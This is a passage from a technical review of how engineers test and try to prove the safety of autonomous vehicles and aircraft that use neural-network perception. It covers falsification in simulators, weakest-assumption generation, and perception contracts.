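Fremont and colleagues used both tools on TaxiNet, with a flight simulator supplying the images. They varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. Each run lasted 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, they relaxed Boeing's requirement slightly. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

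It did so in only 55.2% of about 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. Performance was consistently poor in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft also veered off at about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings.

The results were erratic on clear afternoons, although the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the image during those hours. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared. Shadows were not among the six quantities, but the simulator renders them from the time of day and the weather.

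The researchers then repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates, not the controller, caused all of these failures.

Training a new network on images from the same varied scenarios raised the success rate to 82%. Choosing the training images more evenly raised it to 83% and cut the share of runs that left the runway to 0.6%. A network trained on extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway reached 86%, but did worse elsewhere on the runway. Adding known failures to the training data did not always help. When the researchers added images of the crossing to the 82% network's training set and trained it further, its success rate fell to 73%. They say a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

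### Do the failures occur outside the simulator?

A counterexample from a simulator may depend on something the simulator gets wrong. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked for this using a real autonomous car on a test track and a detailed simulation of the same track. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates, and continues. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted.

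In Seshia's account of the study, 2% of 1,294 simulations violated the safety property, and the team selected seven test cases to run on the track with a dummy as the pedestrian. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. Seshia attributes the failures to perception, because the car's software lost track of the pedestrian several times.

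These percentages are rough because they come from so few cases, but they suggest simulation is a useful way to choose track tests. The remaining 6.7% matter more for proving safety, because in those tests the car was unsafe in conditions where it had been safe in simulation.

### Splitting the drive into pieces

Long simulations take a lot of computation, and much of a simulated drive may be uneventful. In *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023) reduce the computation by dividing the drive instead of the system. In their example, a car must stay 5 to 15 metres behind the car it is following. The cars approach a junction, where the leader turns left, turns right or goes straight on. A box after the junction can confuse the follower's image processing.

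A conventional tool simulates the approach again for every run. The compositional method simulates it only until the pattern of end states stops changing much, then starts separate simulations of the three routes from those end states. If one of these simulations ends in a violation, the whole drive can fail too, because a simulated approach led to the state where that simulation began.

The cars never violated the requirement during the approach. They met it in 91% of left turns, 90% of runs straight on and 88% of right turns, which gives 90% for the whole drive. Simulating complete drives gave 88% but took 3.85 times as many simulation steps. *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia, 2024) reports overall savings of about half the steps when searching for a failure and about three-quarters when estimating a probability.

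The method works only for memoryless requirements, such as "Stay at least 5 metres away", which a tool can check at each moment without information about what happened before. It does not work for "Do not stop more than once", because checking that in a simulation that starts at the junction would require a record of whether the car had already stopped.

Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, remove this restriction by passing a summary of the history, such as the number of stops so far, from each piece to the next. They also simulate straight roads, curves, junctions and roundabouts separately, and combine the results to estimate the outcome for routes they have never simulated. When combining the results, they give more weight to runs whose starting state is likely after the preceding piece.

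They compared these estimates with simulations of complete drives for 28 combinations of route and requirement. Most agreed closely, but the worst estimate was 0.43 instead of 0.31. They attribute the gap to a mismatch between the states where one piece ended and those where the next began. For a single route, the two methods were about equally accurate given the same total computing time, so the saving comes from reusing simulations across many routes.

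### What a proof would still need

People choose in advance which conditions the search covers, and faster simulation does not change that range. In the braking study, the researchers chose the three ways to vary the image and defined by hand how a starting distance corresponds to a position in the picture. The background was always the same desert road. The search could therefore never find a failure that occurs only in rain or at night in a city. The shadow in the TaxiNet study shows that a good simulator can produce effects that nobody listed, but only if its designers included them.

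Even within the chosen range, a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. Testing TaxiNet with all six cloud types and just ten values for each of the other five quantities would take 600,000 runs, or about 208 days of simulated taxiing, and would still leave gaps between the values. Failures can easily fall into these gaps. Inception-v3's error at 4.88 metres, for example, was an isolated point surrounded by images it classified correctly.

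Falsification is still useful alongside proof. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* uses it first to find unsafe starting conditions with little computation, before attempting proofs that require more.

*ScenicProver*, which builds on Scenic, combines proof with testing more directly. In its braking example, a car uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. This argument covers 35% of the cases without any specification for the camera.

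The tool tested the remaining 65% in simulation. After eight hours, it had established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% from testing alone. However, the sensor guarantees were assumed, and the simulated "camera" was the true distance plus a little random noise. The example therefore shows how to limit reliance on an unspecified component, but it did not test a network on images.

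Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia identify two steps that would turn their method into a proof. First, a verification tool would have to prove which starting conditions are safe with each stand-in, instead of estimating this from sample runs. Second, engineers would need a systematic way to cover the entire region of uncertainty. For every starting condition in that region, they would have to rule out every misclassification that could cause a collision, which again requires knowing which images the camera can produce.

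A further gap is that a network that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong can be more dangerous than one that is always wrong. Suppose a car brakes gently when its camera detects an obstacle, otherwise relies on radar to brake hard at close range, and releases the brakes for a second whenever control passes between the two. The car might stop safely with either stand-in, yet collide if the camera detects the obstacle only intermittently. The region of uncertainty would leave out this starting condition, so the search would never examine it. A sound proof would need a stand-in that can give either answer at each moment, or a separate argument that mixed answers are never worse than consistently wrong ones.

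The two stand-ins also require a network with only two possible answers. TaxiNet outputs a distance, which can be wrong by any amount, so there is no single "always-wrong" version of it. To find a limit like the 6 metres in the simplified taxiing loop, engineers have to work out how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate.

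## Can the missing specification be worked out from the rest of the system?

For the simplified aircraft, a few lines of algebra turned the 8-metre property into a 6-metre limit on the network's error. When a system has finitely many states, an algorithm can derive such a requirement automatically. It returns the weakest assumption, the least restrictive one that still guarantees the system-level property.

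A network can break the 6-metre limit and still keep the simplified aircraft on the taxiway. If y is the network's estimate, the aircraft moves from offset x to x − 0.5y + w, where the disturbance w is at most 1 metre in either direction. The aircraft is therefore certain to stay within 8 metres of the centreline exactly when x − 0.5y is between −7 and 7. This condition is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, because if the network breaks it, some disturbance can push the aircraft off the taxiway. On the centreline, it permits any estimate from −14 to 14 metres. At x = 8, it permits any estimate from 2 to 30 metres, so the estimate may be up to 6 metres too low or 22 metres too high.

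### Origins in software verification

Giannakopoulou and colleagues published the algorithm in 2002 as a way to check software components. Their tool reports whether a component satisfies a property in every environment, in none, or only in some. In the last case, it also produces an assumption that describes exactly the environments in which the property holds. They compare this to a game in which the component tries to reach an error and the environment tries to prevent it. The assumption contains all the environment's winning strategies.

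The tool was tried on software for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. One module shared a variable with the main program, and a developer suspected that the two could interfere but could not produce an example. The tool generated a seven-state assumption from a 524-state model. This assumption required the main program to take a lock before reading the variable and keep it until clearing the variable. The main program's design satisfied the assumption, which completed the proof for the design.

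In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed a different approach that starts from the neural network. They suggested grouping similar training inputs into regions and using a verification tool to prove that the network gives the same label throughout each region. The proven regions would form the network's contract. On a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks have only five numerical inputs, they proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong labels.

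For a car that must stop at red lights, such a contract would guarantee the output "red" for images close to known images of red lights. But the car must stop at every red light, including those whose images fall outside the regions the contracts cover. The 2023 study of assumption generation acknowledges that the 2018 proposal left open how to relate network contracts to system-level properties. It solves this problem by starting from the system and working out what the network's outputs must be.

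### The aircraft as a transition system

The algorithm works on labelled transition systems, which are finite sets of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an event. A trace is the sequence of labels along a path from the initial state. When two systems run in parallel, they take steps with shared labels together and all other steps separately. For example, the controller and the aircraft share the label "turn left", so when the controller issues that command, the aircraft's state changes too.

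Păsăreanu and colleagues model TaxiNet's aircraft by dividing its offset and heading into three bands each. The offset is left (−8 to −2.7 metres), centre (−2.7 to 2.7) or right (2.7 to 8). The heading is left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees on either side. This gives nine possible actual states and nine possible estimates.

The controller has three commands, each of which it issues for three of the nine estimates:

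| Command | Estimates (offset, heading) |
| --- | --- |
| Turn right | left, straight; left, left; centre, left |
| Go straight | left, right; centre, straight; right, left |
| Turn left | right, straight; right, right; centre, right |

When an aircraft heading straight turns right, it moves one band to the right and is then heading right. If it then keeps that heading, it moves another band to the right. If it turns left instead, it stays in the same band and straightens out. An error occurs when the aircraft passes the edge of the taxiway, turns right when already heading right, or turns left when already heading left.

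The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. Suppose the network wrongly outputs "left, straight". The controller turns right, which puts the aircraft in the right band, heading right. If the network then outputs "centre, straight", the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. If it outputs "right, right", the controller turns left and the aircraft recovers. In this model, no single wrong estimate can take the aircraft from its initial state to an error, but two in a row can.

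Before looking for an assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues check the system with perfect estimates, much as Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia do with their perfect classifier. They find no errors, so they remove the perception component and allow any estimate at any time. This covers fog, unusual light and deliberately altered images without modelling any of them.

### The algorithm

The algorithm has five steps:

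1. Combine the controller and the dynamics with the error states, and hide every label that the perception component does not share. The hidden labels include the steering commands. The visible ones are the actual states and the estimates.
2. Propagate errors backwards. If a hidden step or an update of the actual state leads to an error, mark the state before that step as an error too, and repeat.
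3. Make the result deterministic, so that each trace leads to only one state. If the same trace can lead to several states, the algorithm combines them into one, and the combined state is an error if any of its members is.
4. Complete the system by adding an arrow for every missing label in every state. These arrows lead to a new "sink" state that allows everything, because the controller and the dynamics never produce the missing behaviour.
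5. Remove the error state and all arrows to it. The remaining traces form the weakest assumption.

Step 2 traces the error back to the last point at which the perception component could have prevented it. Once the network has output "centre, straight" for an aircraft in the right band that is heading right, the command and the departure from the taxiway follow automatically, so the algorithm marks the estimate itself as the fatal step. The 2002 version propagated errors only across hidden steps. The 2023 version also propagates them across updates of the actual state, because the camera observes these updates but cannot prevent them. Otherwise, a component could satisfy the assumption by not observing that the aircraft had left the taxiway.

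Păsăreanu and colleagues prove the following theorem about the resulting assumption A. For every perception component M2,

M2 satisfies A if and only if M1 ‖ M2 satisfies P.

M1 is again the controller with the dynamics, and P is the system-level property. The "if and only if" means that A admits every component that would keep the system safe and no others. The proof assumes that actual states and estimates alternate, as they do when the network produces one estimate for each new state.

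The theorem is about the model, so the assumption can permit behaviour that would be dangerous in reality. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that if the network always outputs "centre, straight", whatever the aircraft's actual state, the aircraft stays safe. It starts in the centre, the controller always steers it straight, and nothing in the model pushes it aside. This network therefore satisfies the weakest assumption without using the camera image, but in the simplified loop the disturbance makes it unsafe.

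### Local rules for the network

The assumption restricts whole sequences of estimates, so testing a network against it requires sequences of images, but most image collections consist of separate labelled images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore extract local rules, each of which lists the safe estimates for one actual state. The procedure looks for every state of the system from step 3 in which some estimate leads to an error. For each one, it writes a rule that permits only the other estimates when the aircraft is in the corresponding actual state.

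For an aircraft in the right band that is heading right, the rule is:

(right, right) ⇒ estimate is (centre, right), (right, straight) or (right, right).

Two of the three permitted estimates are wrong. They are harmless because they lead to the same command as the correct one, which is to turn left. The complete results for the nine-state model are:

| Actual offset and heading | Safe commands | Permitted estimates |
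| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre, straight | all | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, left | straight, turn right | 6 of 9 |
| Centre, right | straight, turn left | 6 of 9 |
| Left, straight | straight, turn right | 6 of 9 |
| Right, straight | straight, turn left | 6 of 9 |
| Left, left | turn right | 3 of 9 |
| Right, right | turn left | 3 of 9 |

The other two actual states never occur in the model, so the procedure produces no rules for them.

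Another theorem states that a perception component that satisfies all the local rules also satisfies the weakest assumption. The converse is false, because a local rule applies even to a state the system would never reach. The network that always outputs "centre, straight" breaks the rule for "right, right", although it never takes the aircraft to that state in the model. The stricter local rules are better for this network, since a gust of wind could well put the aircraft in that state.

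The rules are also a more relevant test than accuracy. An appendix to the 2023 study lists how often TaxiNet gives each estimate in each band, based on the 11,108 images. If the errors in offset and heading are independent, as the study's model assumes, the network gets both bands right about 31% of the time, whether the aircraft is in the left band heading left or in the right band heading right. Yet it satisfies the local rule about 97% of the time on the left and only about 74% on the right. This is because on the left it usually gets the heading right and only the offset wrong, which does not change the command, while on the right it often gets both wrong.

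Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses the rules to help write requirements for the network. They also suggest, as future work, training a network to satisfy the rules instead of matching the exact state, since the extra freedom might produce a better network.

### Leaving out the actual state

During operation, the aircraft has no direct access to its actual state and relies on the perception network to estimate it. An assumption that mentions actual states is therefore hard to check on board. Păsăreanu and colleagues also generate an assumption about the estimates alone, which a runtime monitor can check.

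To do this, they run the same algorithm but hide the actual states as well as the commands. The resulting assumption is at least as strict as the one with actual states. It can be stricter because several actual states can be consistent with the same sequence of estimates, and an estimate is then acceptable only if it is safe in all of them.

Suppose the aircraft may start either in the left band heading left, where it must turn right, or in the right band heading right, where it must turn left. Every estimate leads to an error from at least one of these starts, so an assumption about estimates alone must rule out every estimate. It would reject even a perfect network, which would steer correctly from both starts. An assumption that also covers the actual state requires only the correct turn from each start.

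This problem does not arise in the TaxiNet study, because the aircraft always starts in the centre heading straight, and each command has only one possible effect. The estimates determine the commands, which determine the actual state, so a monitor can work out where the aircraft is in the model. Leaving out the actual states does not make the assumption stricter here, but it could make it much stricter if the starting position were uncertain or wind could move the aircraft.

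### Finer bands and larger models

Three bands for an entire taxiway are very coarse. Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the analysis with up to 101 bands for the offset, keeping three for the heading. They ran it on a MacBook Air using LTSA, a tool for analysing labelled transition systems, and obtained these results for the assumption about estimates alone:

| Offset bands | States in the model of controller and dynamics | States in the assumption | Time (seconds) |
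| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.40 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.92 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.53 |

The assumptions are small because each has only as many states as there are actual states the aircraft can reach, which is seven with three offset bands. Increasing the number of bands from 51 to 101 multiplies the model's size by about four and the running time by 28.

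The number of states in the model is roughly the square of the number of possible estimates. With 101 offset bands and three heading bands, there are 303 possible estimates. If the heading also had 101 bands, there would be 10,201 possible estimates and, if the same relationship held, about 104 million states. Adding speed or a second vehicle would multiply the number of states again. Compositional verification is supposed to avoid this state explosion, but here it occurs within M1. Giannakopoulou and colleagues identify step 3 as the bottleneck because the number of combined states can grow exponentially. They expect such growth to be rare in practice, and in the rover study most of the ambiguity disappeared during error propagation.

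Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping estimates for which the controller issues the same command. With three bands, the nine estimates could be reduced to three groups, one for each command, without losing any information relevant to safety.

A more basic difficulty is that the bands may not represent the real aircraft well. In the model, an aircraft in the left band that turns right moves directly to the centre band. It is never in the left band while heading right, so the model has no rule for that state, although a real aircraft returning from the left edge would pass through it. The model also treats every position in a band alike, and assumes that a correct estimate can always keep the aircraft within the 8-metre limit. But a real aircraft that is 7.9 metres to the right, heading 34 degrees to the right at 5 metres per second, will cross that limit in less than a twentieth of a second,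 whatever the estimate.

The 2023 study does not prove that its discrete model includes every movement of the real aircraft. A model that included them all would need to allow several next states for each command, to account for wind and for different positions within a band. The algorithm can handle this, but the assumption would be stricter and step 3 might take much longer.

### Checking the network against the assumption

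The algorithm establishes ⟨A, M1, P⟩ but not ⟨true, M2, A⟩, the claim that the camera and the network satisfy A. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of this claim "infeasible" because the network is so complex and the camera and environment are so hard to model. Păsăreanu describes it as "difficult (impossible?)" in the slides for a talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

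In the rover study, the component that had to satisfy the assumption was a program with a written design, so a model checker could check whether it did. The local rule for "right, right", by contrast, applies to every image the camera could take when the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right and heading more than about 11.7 degrees to the right. The algorithm determines which outputs are acceptable for those images, but not what the images look like.

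More recent work has not closed this gap. Miao and colleagues also derive a requirement for perception from the rest of the system, but they check the real network against it only by experiment.

Disproving ⟨true, M2, A⟩ is much easier than proving it, because a single run that violates A is enough. TaxiNet breaks the local rule on about a quarter of images from the right band with a rightward heading, and in the study's model it almost certainly violates the assumption too if the aircraft taxis for long enough. The theorem then implies that the system is unsafe in that model without a monitor, but does not give the probability of an accident. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), who include three of the assumption-generation study's four authors, make the same criticism of contracts in general in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. Their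 new method uses probabilities instead.

### Extensions since 2023

Păsăreanu and colleagues listed systems with more than one sensor as future work. The algorithm can already derive an assumption about the combined output of a camera and a laser sensor, but developers would want a separate requirement for each. There may be no single best way to divide the combined assumption. If a car is safe whenever at least one sensor reports an obstacle, developers could require either the camera or the laser sensor to report every obstacle, and neither choice is weaker than the other. *ScenicProver* handles three sensors, but it relies on engineers to write the contracts instead of deriving them.

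In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) pursue a similar training aim without weakest assumptions. They translate safety requirements for the whole system into scores and use these as rewards when fine-tuning a perception network. In simulation, the resulting systems were safer than those with ordinary perception networks. This supports training for safety instead of accuracy, but it does not test the local rules and provides no proof.

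Research on contracts has produced a more general form of the weakest assumption, called the quotient. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) presents it as a way to specify missing components. If the whole system must guarantee G when A holds, and the existing components guarantee G′ when A′ holds, the quotient lets the missing component assume both A and G′ and requires it to guarantee both G and A′. Like the weakest assumption, it is the most permissive requirement that works.

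The quotient does not require a finite number of states. *Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that computes quotients for contracts written as numerical inequalities. In one example, the tool derives the specification of a missing part in a biological circuit from the contracts of two chemical sensors and the desired behaviour of the whole circuit. The condition that x − 0.5y lies between −7 and 7 is a pair of linear inequalities, so requirements of this form do not need bands.

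*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) extends the approach to requirements on continuous signals over time. Its example is a warehouse robot that must stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker. The missing component is the robot's controller, which a language model writes to meet the derived requirement. Perception is one of the existing components, and its contract guarantees a bounded position error as long as the robot does not turn too fast for the camera image and laser scan to line up. The quotient therefore requires the controller to limit how fast the robot turns.

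The TaxiNet analysis places requirements on perception but doesn't require the controller to avoid actions that could degrade it, even though a sharp turn might blur the image. Damera and colleagues, by contrast, take the perception error bound as given. In principle, one could reverse the roles and use the quotient to derive a requirement for perception, but someone would still have to prove that the network meets it.

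*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) studies how far the environment of a finite system can depart from its expected behaviour before a given controller becomes unsafe. There can be several answers, none of which includes the others, and the paper's running example has at least three. Engineers can add constraints to exclude departures that are physically impossible. They would need to make similar judgements about perception errors, because the weakest assumption accounts for every possible sequence of estimates, including many that no real network would produce.

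*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a method for continuous motion that checks safety up to a fixed time under the worst combination of estimation errors and disturbances. It uses the equations of motion, so it avoids the artificial jumps between bands. But engineers must supply the set of possible errors at the start, whereas the 2023 algorithm derives the acceptable estimates.

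## Can a set of tolerable errors take the place of the specification?

The algorithm of Păsăreanu and colleagues divides the taxiway into bands and computes the acceptable estimates without using the network. Sayan Mitra's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and its collaborators treat position and angle as continuous quantities and use samples of the network's errors to decide what to require of it. The result is a perception contract, which assigns a set of allowed estimates to each actual state.

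### Conformance and correctness

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract by two requirements. Let h(x, c) again be the estimate that the sensor and network produce in state x under conditions c, and let M(x) be the set of allowed estimates.

- Conformance: h(x, c) is in M(x) for every state x and all conditions c in the ranges considered.
- Correctness: the closed loop meets its safety requirement even if the estimate at each step can be any member of M(x).

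Correctness and conformance are the two premises of the assume-guarantee rule, so if both hold, the real system is safe. Correctness concerns the controller and the dynamics, and conformance discharges the assumption about perception.

For the simplified aircraft, a contract could allow every estimate within 6 metres of the actual offset. The earlier algebra proves the system correct under this contract, but whether the camera and the network conform to it remains open.

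A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. One could use the largest set of estimates that keeps the system safe, as the weakest assumption does. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, argue that for continuous systems this set may have no reasonably simple formula. They therefore look for a simpler subset that still contains the estimates the network tends to produce.

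### Fitting a contract to a lane-keeping network

The group's earlier name for such a set was "approximate abstraction". An abstraction in the strict sense covers everything that a component can do, while an approximate one may miss some of it. The method appeared in 2022 in the work of Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. A doctoral thesis by Hsieh (2023), *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, describes it in four steps:

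1. Divide the states into cells, collect images from each cell, and run the network on them.
2. In each cell, use linear regression to find the network's typical estimate for a given true value. This is the centre of the allowed set.
3. Find the distance from the centre to the nearest estimate that would make the controller break the safety condition, taking the worst state in the cell. The allowed set is a ball with a radius just below this distance.
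4. Measure how many estimates from a separate set of test images fall inside the ball. Hsieh calls this share the precision.

The simplified taxiing loop shows how the third step works. Suppose regression finds that the network's typical estimate at offset x is 0.8x + 1 metres. An estimate y is safe exactly when x − 0.5y is between −7 and 7, that is, when y is between 2x − 14 and 2x + 14. In the cell from 6 to 8 metres, the worst state is x = 8. The typical estimate there is 7.4 metres and the lowest safe estimate is 2 metres, which gives a radius of 5.4 metres. In the cell from −8 to −6 metres, the worst state is x = −8, where the typical estimate is −5.4 metres and the highest safe estimate is −2 metres. The radius is only 3.4 metres because the network's bias of 1 metre shifts its estimates towards the unsafe ones on that side.

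Such a ball excludes some harmless estimates. At x = 8, the weakest assumption permits estimates from 2 to 30 metres, but the ball permits only those from 2 to 12.8 metres.

Hsieh applied the method to a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle that must stay in a lane 4 metres wide. LaneNet finds the lane markings in the camera image, and other software uses them to calculate the vehicle's distance from the lane's centre and its angle to the lane. Hsieh divided the range of distances up to 1.2 metres and angles up to 15 degrees into 40, 80 or 160 cells, with at least 300 images for each cell. The images showed roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn.

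As an extra check, Hsieh ran CBMC, a verification tool for C programs, on the controller's code with the allowed sets in place of the camera and LaneNet. The code passed. This check matters because code can differ from the equations it implements. For instance, the controller's formula contains a division, so the program must avoid dividing by zero.

With 160 cells, precision exceeded 90% in several. Smaller cells help because a straight line fits the network's behaviour better over a short range, and because a bad state limits the radius for fewer other states. Precision also rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads.

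In the middle of the lane, however, precision was close to zero. The safety condition required that the vehicle's tracking error, a combination of distance and angle, never increase from one step to the next. If the vehicle is 1 centimetre right of centre and the network places it 1 centimetre left of centre, the controller steers right and the tracking error increases. The estimate therefore counts as unacceptable, even though the vehicle is in no danger.

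Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for this explanation in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, an earlier version of the work. When they changed the formula for the tracking error, the low-precision cells moved. These cells formed a band along the centre of the lane when the formula counted only distance, but shrank to a spot where distance and angle are both near zero when it combined the two as the length of a vector. The network was the same each time, so the low precision in those cells came from the safety condition.

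Hsieh found much the same pattern for a farm robot that drives between rows of crops using estimates from ResNet-18. The robot must stay within 0.38 metres of the middle to avoid hitting the plants. It must also stay within 30 degrees of the row's direction, because beyond that angle the network becomes highly inaccurate and the robot may not recover.

An estimate's accuracy can depend strongly on the state. The thesis also studies drones that estimate each other's relative positions by comparing images from downward-facing cameras. In 10,000 simulated samples, the worst errors grew with the distance between the drones and rose sharply beyond about 14 metres, where the two images overlap too little for the software to match enough features. A single error limit for all distances would have to allow for the largest errors even when the drones are close together, so Hsieh used a limit that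 increases in steps with distance.

### Contracts that distinguish harmless errors

A ball sets the same limit on errors in every direction. Astorga and colleagues use decision trees instead, which can accept a large error in one direction and reject a small one in another.

One method begins with pairs of actual and estimated values from images on which the controller acts safely. A learning algorithm builds a tree of yes-or-no tests that accepts all these pairs. An optimisation solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the safety condition. If the solver finds one, the algorithm adds it as an example to reject and builds a new tree. The process ends when the solver finds no such pair.

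One of the resulting contracts applies when the vehicle is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and pointing slightly towards it. Let a be how far, in metres, the network underestimates the distance from the centre, and let b be the error in the angle in radians. If a + b is below 0.163, the contract requires only that b is below 0.132. If a + b is larger, it must stay below 0.415, and the estimated angle must meet a further condition. Perfect perception satisfies the contract, since a and b are then both zero. The contract doesn't limit how far the network may overestimate the distance, presumably because the controller then steers harder towards the centre.

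Astorga and colleagues also relaxed the safety condition so that a small tracking error may increase as long as it stays below a threshold. This removed the difficulty in the middle of the lane. They used 24,144 images in 40 regions and allowed speeds from 2.5 to 3 metres per second. In 30 of the regions, the controller acted safely on every training image, and the method found a contract for each. For the other 10, it found contracts that accepted all the safe estimates and excluded the dangerous ones. It also succeeded in all 25 regions for the farm robot, using 7,733 images.

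Astorga and colleagues compared the ball and tree contracts on the lane-keeping system at a fixed speed. In regions where some training estimates were dangerous, the balls contained 51% of the safe estimates on average, while the trees contained all of them. The trees took about 95 seconds per region to compute, compared with about 5 for the balls, and the tree method failed to find a contract in some regions.

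On 800 new simulated drives, the trees classified 99.89% of estimates correctly in the regions where all training estimates were safe, and 88.57% in the other regions. A dangerous estimate counts as a success here if the tree rejects it, even though a network that produces such an estimate has broken the contract, so these figures do not measure conformance.

Even correctness was not always fully proved. Rounding and approximate trigonometry sometimes led the solver to return false counterexamples. When every counterexample it returned was false, Astorga and colleagues treated the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that this is not a proof.

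### Landing an aircraft by camera

In the lane studies, the safety condition determines how large the allowed sets can be. Li and colleagues instead fit a ball large enough to contain a chosen share of the sampled estimates, then look for conditions in which a contract of that kind is safe.

Their main example is a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away and 120 metres up. A network finds certain points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking boxes along its path or break off the landing. The researchers varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

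The algorithm computes a region that contains every position the aircraft could reach if the estimates take any value in the allowed sets. If this region lies inside the boxes, this proves correctness. If part of it lies outside, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes some of the light conditions, fits a new contract and tries again. If the region lies completely outside the boxes at some moment, the algorithm reports a counterexample.

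After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a contract and a range of light conditions for which the proof succeeded. The contract contained 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates. All 30 test landings in the permitted conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the excluded conditions broke it. When starting heights ranged from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from the states it identified failed.

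The excluded conditions included some with near-normal ambient light, in which the network did badly because glare from the sun hid the points on the runway. In dimmer light, the same sun angles improved its performance.

Li and colleagues also tested a racing drone that flies through a series of gates. Its perception was so sensitive to fog and light that they aimed for a conformance rate of only 70%, and their contract reached 72.4% on the samples. The drone completed all 20 test flights safely in the permitted conditions and failed 19 of 20 outside them.

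Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extend the method from safety to stability in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. The aircraft must converge to within about 3.6 metres of its intended path rather than only stay inside given limits. They prove this with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its target and must decrease for every allowed estimate whenever the aircraft is outside the target region. They found suitable contracts for simulator images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow.

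### What a conformance rate is worth

The landing proof shows that the aircraft is safe if every estimate lies in its allowed set. But the algorithm is designed to choose sets that leave out some of the sampled estimates, 7.6% of them in the final contract. The network that the contract describes therefore does not meet the proof's condition.

The 30 test landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6% conformed, so an average landing included about 14 that the proof does not cover. One landing left the region that was supposed to contain every possible path. It still met the requirement, but this does not follow from the proof. An aircraft can often recover from an isolated bad estimate, and a contract that applies to each estimate separately does not account for this.

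Even when a high percentage of individual estimates conform, few journeys may be free of violations. The lane-keeping controller in the study by Astorga and colleagues acts 20 times a second. If 90% of estimates conformed and the errors were independent, only about 12% of one-second intervals would contain no violation. Hsieh also warns against treating precision as the probability that the system is safe, because the test images may come from a different distribution than the states and conditions the vehicle encounters.

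In the landing study, conformance depended on the distribution of samples. It was 92.4% on samples spread over a broad range of states but 98.6% along actual landings. For the drone, the corresponding figures were 72.4% and 93.6%. The difference was favourable in both cases, but nothing guarantees this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results make sense only if the distribution of samples stays the same when the system is in use.

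The statistical argument also has a weakness. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a rate measured on random samples is likely to differ from the true rate. The inequality applies when the contract is fixed before the samples are drawn, but they apply it to the samples they used to fit the contract. A contract tends to fit those samples better than new ones. Hsieh avoids this problem by using separate test images. With 300 test images in a cell, the true precision is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured precision, with 90% confidence.

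The 2025 landing study has a similar gap between its definition of a contract and its algorithm. The definition requires a contract to hold in every state and under all permitted conditions, but the algorithm is designed only to reach a chosen rate of conformance. The study's proof of stability therefore needs full conformance as an extra assumption.

In the published studies, the researchers estimate from samples whether the uncertainty in a network's output stays within certain bounds, and Astorga and colleagues state that conformance "cannot be formally proven". Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* makes the result sound stronger by saying that the researchers can prove that the uncertainty stays within those bounds. The article does describe correctness fairly when it quotes the roboticist Luca Carlone, who says "You don't need perfect perception", only perception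 good enough not to endanger safety.

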